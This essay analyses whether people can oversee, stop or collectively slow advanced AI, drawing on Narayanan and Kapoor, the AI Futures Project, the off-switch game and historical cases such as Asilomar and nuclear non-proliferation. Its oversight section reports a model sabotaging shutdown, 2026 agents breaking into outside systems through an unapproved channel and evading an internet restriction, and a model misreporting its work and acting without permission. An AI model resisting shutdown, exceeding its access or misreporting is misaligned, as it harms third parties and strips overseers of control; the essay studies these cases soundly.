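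Slow adoption also doesn't mean that society is collectively steering a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. This is because the system is hard to reform, not because anyone chose the old technology as the best policy. An institution that can't adopt useful technology may be just as bad at keeping dangerous technology out.

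### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI built and put to use within the next decade would not be normal at all. They define strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

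They also agree about much of the near future. They thought AI systems might reach top scores on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, and results from 2026 suggest this was a reasonable guess. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the world of 2025, with people still doing most jobs.

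The two sides disagree about how strong AGI might come about. The three signatories from *AI 2027* had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, and they expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They expect people to outdo the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. According to the statement, if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful.

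All five signatories also say that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything remotely like one, would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement is significant because, if the dangers came only from wide use, rapid progress that a company kept to itself would be little cause for alarm.

They had already conceded in a footnote to their September 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement (repeatedly improving themselves). In the main text, however, they said the thesis would hold even then. By July 2026, Narayanan was stating the condition in the opening of his keynote, where he said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

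He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is plausible, since employers would still need time to reorganise. But people could lose control of an AI system long before it had taken many of their jobs.

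## Whether people can oversee and stop AI systems

The last premise of the singularity argument is that people will not be able to stop or redirect the machines. Overseeing a particular system means noticing that it is doing something wrong and stopping it before it does serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do this with methods engineers already have. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell think a very capable system would have a reason to keep people from doing so. For years both sides argued mostly from theory and analogy, but in 2026 AI agents got into computers they had no permission to use, and people had to find and stop them.

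### Intelligence and access

The argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine's effect on the world depends on its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and not on its intelligence.
2. An AI system has only as much power as people give it, through access to money, equipment, networks and data.
3. Engineers can limit and supervise that access by ordinary means, without first working out how to make machines want the right things.
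4. As AI does more of the work, people will spend more of their time supervising it.

Conclusion: people will stay in control even of AI far more advanced than today's.

History supports the first premise. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they can cross an ocean in a day because they have aeroplanes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is one of people's tools, so it should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people. Whether they are right depends on the task. For some years after 1997, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but today's programs gain little or nothing from human help.

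The AI Futures Project mocks the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. It points out that size is hard to define too, since nobody can say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a man, yet a jumbo jet is certainly larger than both. This is a good reply about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't answer the point about power, because a very intelligent system can still be under human control, just as a brilliant person can be kept in prison.

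The second premise is more doubtful, because a machine could get more access than people intended to give it. It might talk someone into granting it, as Vinge's prisoner did, or find a flaw in the software meant to keep it out.

### Ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which means training a model so it can be trusted to make safety decisions itself. The other is having a person approve every action, which they expect to fail because the person will either approve actions without properly checking them or work so slowly that a less careful competitor wins. They prefer the many methods in between, which engineers already use for other software and machinery. The table applies these methods to an imaginary agent that pays a company's bills.

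| Control | How it might work for the agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the permissions a task needs) | It can pay approved suppliers but can't add new ones |
| Monitoring | A manager gets an alert when a payment looks unusual |
| Circuit breaker | Payments stop automatically once the day's total passes a limit |
| Fail-safe | If the agent crashes, no money goes out |
| Audit | Accountants test it with false invoices before the company uses it, and again every few months |
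| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that the payment software cannot exceed the limit |

None of these requires anyone to know the agent's goals. If the agent is dishonest or stupid, the company loses at most one day's limit. But a restricted agent is also less useful, and a busy manager will be tempted to raise the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why alignment is a weak defence is phishing, where fraudsters send emails pretending to be from a bank or an employer. A model asked to write such an email often can't tell whether the request comes from the bank or a fraudster, so they put more trust in spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. Their argument is convincing when a person misuses a model, but less so when the agent itself causes the trouble, because stopping it is then left to whoever it happens to attack.

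The AI Futures Project accepts these controls for AI that is close to human ability. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps people survive long enough to find something better. But it compares relying on these controls permanently to relying on a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service that has targeted someone. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry that their employees might be spies, because employees already have inside access. The project thinks a superintelligent system would be more like the spy than the criminal, so people would need to be sure of its loyalty.

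The two camps disagree less about the AI systems of the next few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that nobody has solved alignment, so safety can't depend on training alone. Both want independent audits and want to keep AI from running critical systems by itself. They disagree mainly about whether the same measures will be enough later on.

To support the fourth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the industrial revolution, which redefined work almost completely. Most work had been physical, but afterwards machines did much of the lifting while people tended them. Narayanan predicts in his slides that most future tasks will consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it. He told Persuasion that a person still has to answer for the code that AI writes. But a person can be answerable for work without understanding it, and such supervision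 may become a formality.

### Coffee and self-preservation

Some researchers have argued that an AI system won't resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to protect itself. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, disputed this in 2008, arguing that a machine can't achieve its goal if it isn't running, so it has a reason to stay on whatever the goal is. Russell gives the example of a robot that "can't fetch the coffee" if it is dead. Bostrom argued more generally, in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), that very different goals require many of the same intermediate steps, including staying in operation and acquiring resources.

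The argument requires a machine that plans ahead, can predict that people might stop it, and pursues its goal strongly enough to act on that prediction, but the machine doesn't have to feel fear. Self-preservation is of little use to a language model that answers one question and stops, but it is more useful to an agent that works on a task for days. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions were to allow the shutdown. The training may simply have taught o3 to finish tasks whatever the obstacle, rather than to want to survive, but a person trying to shut it down would see the same behavior either way.

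Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would leave its off switch alone. Russell was one of them. The game has a person and a robot, and the robot has a plan whose value to the person it doesn't know for certain. It can carry out the plan at once without giving her a chance to object, it can switch itself off, or it can show her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for her. Its incentive to wait is

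Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the plan to the person, π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan of that value, and E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value the robot expects from waiting. The second is the larger of the value it expects from acting at once and zero, the value of switching itself off.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to her and a bad one is worth −30. The table shows the expected value of each choice, depending on how sure the robot is that the plan is good.

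| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who errs one time in ten | Highest error rate at which the robot will wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 3% |

A robot never does worse by waiting for approval from a person who never errs, because she blocks only its bad plans. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure its plan is good and the person errs one time in ten, it does better to bypass her, because most of her vetoes would be mistakes. Bypassing a person is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch.

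The robot accepts shutdown if it is unsure enough of what people want and thinks they choose well enough. Designers can't just make it as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless, and uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot has about what people want and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers people who know less than the robot. Even a perfectly rational person may then switch it off for reasons the robot knows to be mistaken, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

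The result also gives limited comfort because the robot in the game already wants what is best for the person, and getting a machine to want that is most of the alignment problem. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about her wishes only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had another way to learn them, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself. And engineers don't build today's language models with an explicit estimate of how unsure the models are about human wishes.

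Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the game's assumption that the robot can disable its switch. If the robot can't reach the switch, its preference doesn't matter. This is why they want to keep the limits on AI outside the system. Bostrom and Russell argue that a capable machine would have a motive to get past such limits, but their argument doesn't prove that the machine would succeed.

### Whether AI can talk people round

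The limits on an AI system include people, and someone who has a password might be persuaded to give it away. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predicted the same for forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They reasoned that chance plays such a large part in both areas that people are already close to the best possible performance. In chess, by contrast, human players are limited by how much they can calculate.

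The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argued that someone who had only met people from one village would not have predicted that a figure like Ronald Reagan could exist.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested persuasion in nearly 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The researchers were mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and could win £1,000.

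| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in those two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In a later experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

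This does not quite refute the prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. People can change their minds about policy or give 20 pence to a children's charity without doing that. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, since researchers would have to try to talk people into harming themselves. But the reason behind the prediction, that the best debaters are near the limit of what a conversation can achieve, looks weak, because the AI moved people two-thirds further.

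The AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is fairly good news for ordinary controls, since a company can limit how much an AI system writes to the person who supervises it, though the company would then lose much of the speed it was paying for.

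Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers asked about opinions again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later. This fading matters a good deal for elections but less for oversight, because a system needs to convince a supervisor only once to get something approved.

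The most worrying finding for a supervisor is that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. False claims also persuaded them about as well as true ones. Participants in an online survey had little reason to check, and a professional auditor would presumably look at the records, but an audit that relies on the system's own explanations is of little use.

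Forecasting is a less decisive test. A score of 85 per cent correct means nothing if the questions are easy, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, so forecasters have to be compared on the same questions. On one question, two AI forecasters gave probabilities of 8.8 and 7 per cent, and a human with an excellent record gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the wording. These similar forecasts don't show that the AI forecasters are better. In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and programs, a program from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore held in that round, though AI has improved a great deal since then.

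### Who noticed the break-ins

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The discovery came nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

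METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that the test involved about 1,200 agents. They should have had no contact with one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, adds that agents also got into parts of OpenAI's internal systems, and that a research model the company had never meant to release was mainly responsible.

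Nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face, so the incident is a clear counterexample to the premise that AI systems have only the power people grant them. It also gives some support to Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them, and breaking into another company's computers looked like a useful step towards completing their task. This doesn't suggest that they were trying to avoid being switched off.

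According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic then disclosed that three of its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest test took place in April, and the company announced the breaches on 30 July, at least three months later.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the training run, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

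Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that these were ordinary engineering failures, in which somebody configured a test badly or didn't watch a network closely enough, and that engineers know how to fix them. But the companies employ some of the best engineers in the world, and they were testing the ability that makes an escape likely. If they can get the controls wrong under those conditions, a regional bank probably can too.

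### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI reacted more strongly than companies usually do to a security problem. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for models it meant to release. Стандарт links the decision to the July break-ins, while Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, links it to risks the company had found in its next model, Astra. Both explanations could be true. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

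OpenAI described the new model as better than its predecessors at respecting the limits of a task and less likely to make misleading claims about its own abilities. It also said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control. It did so within the month, after the incident of 20 September, by pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models and their use with software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

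OpenAI also gave up its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October after the model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), GPT-6.1 wrote better than earlier models and needed less help with long tasks, but it was more likely than the previous version to misreport what it had and hadn't done. It sometimes started work without asking permission, and it tried to use outside services when that might not be safe. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's standard.

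This is how an audit should work. People tested a model before its release, found it less trustworthy than the previous one, and withheld it, even though it performed better and competitors were not holding back their own. But OpenAI stopped only the release. InfoCity reports that the training pause did not cover GPT-6.1 and that OpenAI hopes to train further models on top of it. OpenAI also plans to research why the model behaves as it does, which suggests that the company doesn't yet know. The July break-ins began inside a company, with a model that was not for sale, so keeping a model off the market removes only part of the danger.

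### Working brakes or late warnings

Somebody who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can point out that people stopped the agents every time, and that the damage was small compared with that of an ordinary large cyberattack. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product launch, and it has since added a system for monitoring agents and stricter rules for engineers who test them. The response also got quicker. In July an outside company raised the alarm, but in September OpenAI itself stopped the training run, and the public knew within nine days. That is much faster than the response to social media, where Narayanan told Persuasion that policymakers took well over a decade to recognize the problems.

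By the AI Futures Project's reasoning, OpenAI was slow to discover whose agents they were, nine days after the attack began. If all 1,200 agents had worked without a break for those nine days, they would have done about thirty years of work in total. They were also not very good at hiding, or not trying to, since a victim that had no warning noticed them within days. More capable agents might go unnoticed for longer and do more in that time. People also learned of each weakness in the controls only because an agent had got through it.

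Past AI incidents are consistent with both the prediction that humans will keep control and the prediction that they will lose it, because the two differ about future failures. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by investigating crashes, a method that works as long as enough people survive each failure to investigate it. If AI systems improve slowly, companies can probably learn to control them in the same way. But if a system becomes much more capable between incidents, earlier lessons may not help much.

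The record of 2026 therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor more on today's systems than on the far more advanced ones they also have in mind. People could still stop every agent they found. They were much worse at finding agents than at stopping them, and a more capable and less honest system would make finding them harder. When OpenAI did stop, it also decided when to start again.

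## Whether societies can refuse or slow a technology

No law required OpenAI to pause its training in 2026, and none set the terms for starting again. A company can stop its own machines, but this does little to slow the technology if its rivals carry on. Slowing it requires a whole society, or several together, to act. Vinge thought such efforts would fail, because a ban on superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

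Some people argue that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology. Historians and philosophers were debating that claim long before people began to worry about chatbots.

### Strong and weak determinism

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, calls technological determinism naive if it allows for no influence except technology's internal dynamic. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul came close to this view. His book *The Technological Society* (1954) is about "technique", his term for every method people have worked out for doing something as efficiently as possible, from assembly lines to advertising. He argued that once one method is clearly the most efficient, people adopt it automatically, and whoever seems to be choosing only records which method gave the best result.

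Ellul's determinism is hard to refute. If a town turns down a motorway, a follower of Ellul can say that the motorway wasn't the most efficient option, all things considered. But a theory that can explain every refusal afterwards does little to predict the next one. Few historians go as far as Ellul. Martin, reviewing the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, finds it hard to name any historian of technology who accepts strict determinism.

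The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended a weaker version. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner thought that production technology develops in a roughly fixed order. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. A steam engine requires some knowledge of steam and workers who can cast large iron cylinders accurately. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit.

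Heilbroner was more cautious about the effects on society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive at the same hour and managers to supervise them, but it can belong to a capitalist or to the Soviet state. He wrote that the computer would certainly bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but that nobody could say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James.

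Even if Heilbroner is right that technologies develop in a set order, the order only limits how early each one can arrive. A society that has hand-mills doesn't have to go on to build steam-mills. Heilbroner accepted this, and gave the example of interchangeable machine parts, which failed to catch on in France and England for lack of government interest or demand, then succeeded in America with government support. He thought determinism described a particular period of history, in which the market had set off technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He concluded that determinism would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

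### Snowmobiles in Lapland

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner suggested the term "technological drift" because he thought "determinism" was the wrong word for what Heilbroner had described. On this view, technology is out of control because many people introduce new things for narrow reasons and nobody steers the overall result.

His best illustration comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to their district in the 1960s to go fishing. The herders soon adopted it because it let them round up their reindeer in a single operation. They no longer had to spend the winter with the animals, so the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups put too much strain on pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money, and many families had to sell their animals and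 give up herding. A highly egalitarian society soon split into winners and losers.

The herders freely adopted the snowmobile, but not the consequences that followed. By the time a family knew it would lose, it could campaign for little except compensation. Winner thought this was a general weakness of democratic politics, which relies on people organising to defend their interests. They can't do so if they discover those interests only after the damage is done. In *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983) he wrote that people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes to the conditions of their own lives.

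Drift sounds more hopeful than determinism, because people who are drifting can start paying attention. Winner himself was not very hopeful. He mocked reformers who thought that more research and more vigilant citizens would put things right, because he doubted that anyone can foresee the consequences of an action in a world where everything is connected. But the Skolts didn't need perfect foresight. If one district had tried snowmobiles for five years while the others waited, the others would have seen most of the consequences in advance.

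### Bicycles and power stations

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, attacked the idea that technology has an internal dynamic. Their main example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Young, athletic men liked that it was fast and dangerous, while women and older men saw a machine that they might easily fall off. Different groups saw different problems in the same object, which Pinch and Bijker call "interpretative flexibility", so engineers had no single answer as to which design was best.

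The air tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists were unimpressed until riders who used it started winning. According to Rosen's summary in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the bicycle's design took nineteen years to settle on low wheels, a chain driving the back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. By then it suited women, older men and racers.

This is a good reply to Ellul, because "most efficient" meant nothing until people had decided what a bicycle was for. It is a weaker reply to Vinge, because the groups who shaped the bicycle all wanted a bicycle of some kind. *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes on the case, lists "anti-cyclists" among the groups involved, but these people, who wanted no bicycles at all, had no lasting success.

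The historian Thomas Hughes thought critics of technological determinism were right about new systems, which are easy to shape, and determinists were right about large old ones, which have "momentum". *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with him, mentions that nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years. Hardly any council could do that now. According to *Momentum*, an introduction to the idea, a large system tends to continue in the same direction once people have made and carried out the basic decisions. The companies that run it buy up their suppliers and keep expanding, sometimes for sound technical reasons. A power company, for instance, works more efficiently when it serves a wide area whose customers need electricity at different hours.

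People also develop new technologies to suit an established system. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how iron hulls and electric motors disturbed the magnetic compasses on ships. Navies had too much invested in iron ships to go back to wood, so Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which magnetism doesn't affect.

### Collingridge's dilemma

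Momentum matters more if people can't tell early on where a technology is heading, and David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually can't. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is often so much part of the economic and social fabric "that its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

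*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, looks back over forty years and finds that industrial democracies have controlled these risks much better than Collingridge expected. His dilemma is therefore false if taken literally to mean that nobody can ever control a technology's risks. A new machine may do harm in a familiar way. People didn't need to understand a new kind of engine in detail to know that its exhaust would be bad for their lungs. Governments let manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road, but eventually required them to make cleaner ones. The article counts such delayed regulation as a success only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

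The article also reports that control has gone badly when risks work in ways people have only just identified, depend heavily on how people react to the technology, or come from capabilities too broad to define well. AI seems to fit all three descriptions. However, the article finds that societies have coped fairly well with risks that arise during research rather than from products already in use. The break-ins of July 2026 arose during research, so such risks may be easier to manage than the rest of the problem.

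AI in 2026 also fits neither half of the dilemma neatly. It is still early in that most firms have hardly begun to reorganise around it. But the big technology companies are already spending so heavily on computing capacity that their investors will resist any rule that leaves it idle. People may face the disadvantages of both stages at once, since they don't yet know what the technology will do and changing course is already expensive.

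The same article describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and because large catches are profitable, politicians tend to accept the higher estimates. If so, they will probably treat uncertainty about AI the same way.

### The argument from competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave determinism its strongest form in 2015. He thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on scale. Someone who studies one workshop over ten years will see people making choices. Someone who studies many countries over centuries will see the same technologies win again and again. He explains this by military and economic competition, and his argument goes roughly like this:

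1. Societies make different choices about new technologies.
2. Some technologies make the societies that adopt them richer or stronger in war.
3. Societies that refuse these technologies fall behind, and then either copy their rivals or lose to them.

Conclusion: in the long run such technologies spread, whatever most people wanted.

Competition can drive the adoption of a technology even if machines have no tendency of their own, just as natural selection can lengthen animals' necks without the animals wanting longer ones. Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about governments in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so leaders do more to speed adoption when competition between states is fiercer.

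Japan illustrates both the argument and its limits. In the seventeenth century its rulers largely closed the country, tightly controlled guns and banned ocean-going ships. They could do this for over two hundred years because nobody strong enough was challenging them. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1905 Japan had built a modern army and navy and defeated Russia. Qing China faced the same sort of threat and suffered severely from foreign competition, but failed to modernise its state in time. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, point out that states are not equally able to modernise.

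*No True Scotland* by Maas collects cases of premodern societies whose technology took surprisingly different paths. Maas concludes that there are more workable paths than people naively assume, though he discusses the objection that such cases may have little bearing on the modern era. Brown and Duguid note that many countries adopted nuclear power mainly because others had, so copying a technology is not always a sign that it offers a real advantage.

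Dafoe's argument allows exceptions for technologies that give their owners little advantage, and for those that rivals agree to give up when each can check that the others have done so. Three cases from the second half of the twentieth century show how often these exceptions occur.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists did so.

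About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the danger. For risky experiments, these included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened. By 1982, diabetics in the United States could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

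Restraint was fairly easy for the scientists at Asilomar. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the American ones depended on government grants that they could lose. A scientist who cheated could not have published the results, which would have defeated the purpose of the work. For most of them, the delay lasted only months. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can stop for a while to think, but hardly evidence that a society can refuse a technology, since nobody there wanted to refuse one. The industry was also tiny, and the meeting might have gone differently if ten companies had already been selling insulin made with recombinant DNA.

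### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy later treated this as a model of relinquishment. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 with no system of inspections.

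The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and then secretly broke it with a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

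Both sides of the argument can use the case of biological weapons. The treaty failed to stop the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, which supports those who say that rivals will cheat. But the United States refused these weapons for decades while the Soviet Union was building them, and didn't suffer for it. The United States lost very little by giving them up, because germs are slow and unreliable on a battlefield and may infect the side that releases them, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet programme also shows that a ban without inspections can leave honest countries unaware of what dishonest ones are doing.

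### Nuclear weapons after 1963

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work on weapons and stopped, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

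Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and to admit inspectors, and in return received help with civil nuclear power. The inspectors' job was easier because a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that are hard to hide. Germany, Japan and others could also rely on American protection, so they had less to fear from going without nuclear weapons. Both superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, and they pressed their own allies not to acquire nuclear weapons.

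The limited spread of nuclear weapons is probably the best evidence against the claim that nobody can hold back a technology that brings power. Dozens of countries could have built a bomb and did not. But restraint was much weaker among countries that already had one. The world's stockpile kept growing after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968 and reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. The treaty also failed to stop North Korea, which left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

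### What made restraint work

In these cases, restraint lasted when few people could do the dangerous thing, when others could see them doing it, when giving it up required little sacrifice, and when somebody could punish a breach. No case fully met all four conditions. The table compares these cases with advanced AI.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI in 2026 |
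|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few can do it | Yes | No | Yes, because the material is hard to make | A few companies lead, with others not far behind |
| Others can see a breach | Mostly | No | Mostly | They can see data centres, but not what runs on them |
| Restraint costs little | Yes, a few months | Yes, for a nuclear power | Yes, for protected allies | No |
| Somebody can punish a breach | Yes, by withdrawing grants | Hardly | Partly, through sanctions and allies | Not yet |

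The greatest obstacle to refusing AI is how much people would have to give up. A country that gave up anthrax weapons lost nothing its citizens wanted, whereas AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers. Strong models that anyone can download are also hard to restrict, because no government can recall a file that people all over the world have copied. The largest systems are easier to control because they need giant data centres, which are hard to hide.

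### AI companies and governments in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to the Semafor report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is an example of Dafoe's mechanism. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company followed this rule, none would pause.

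Seven months later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". This need not be a change of mind, since someone can consistently think that a pause is useless alone but worthwhile together. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

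The evaluators are the cheapest part of the plan and the only part a company can carry out alone. Competing firms that agree to slow down may break competition law, so they would probably need government permission. They would also need all the important firms to join. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested within days that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

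The American government has been willing to help oversee AI but not to help slow it down. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could meet all of these terms without slowing its work. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. In the same week he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

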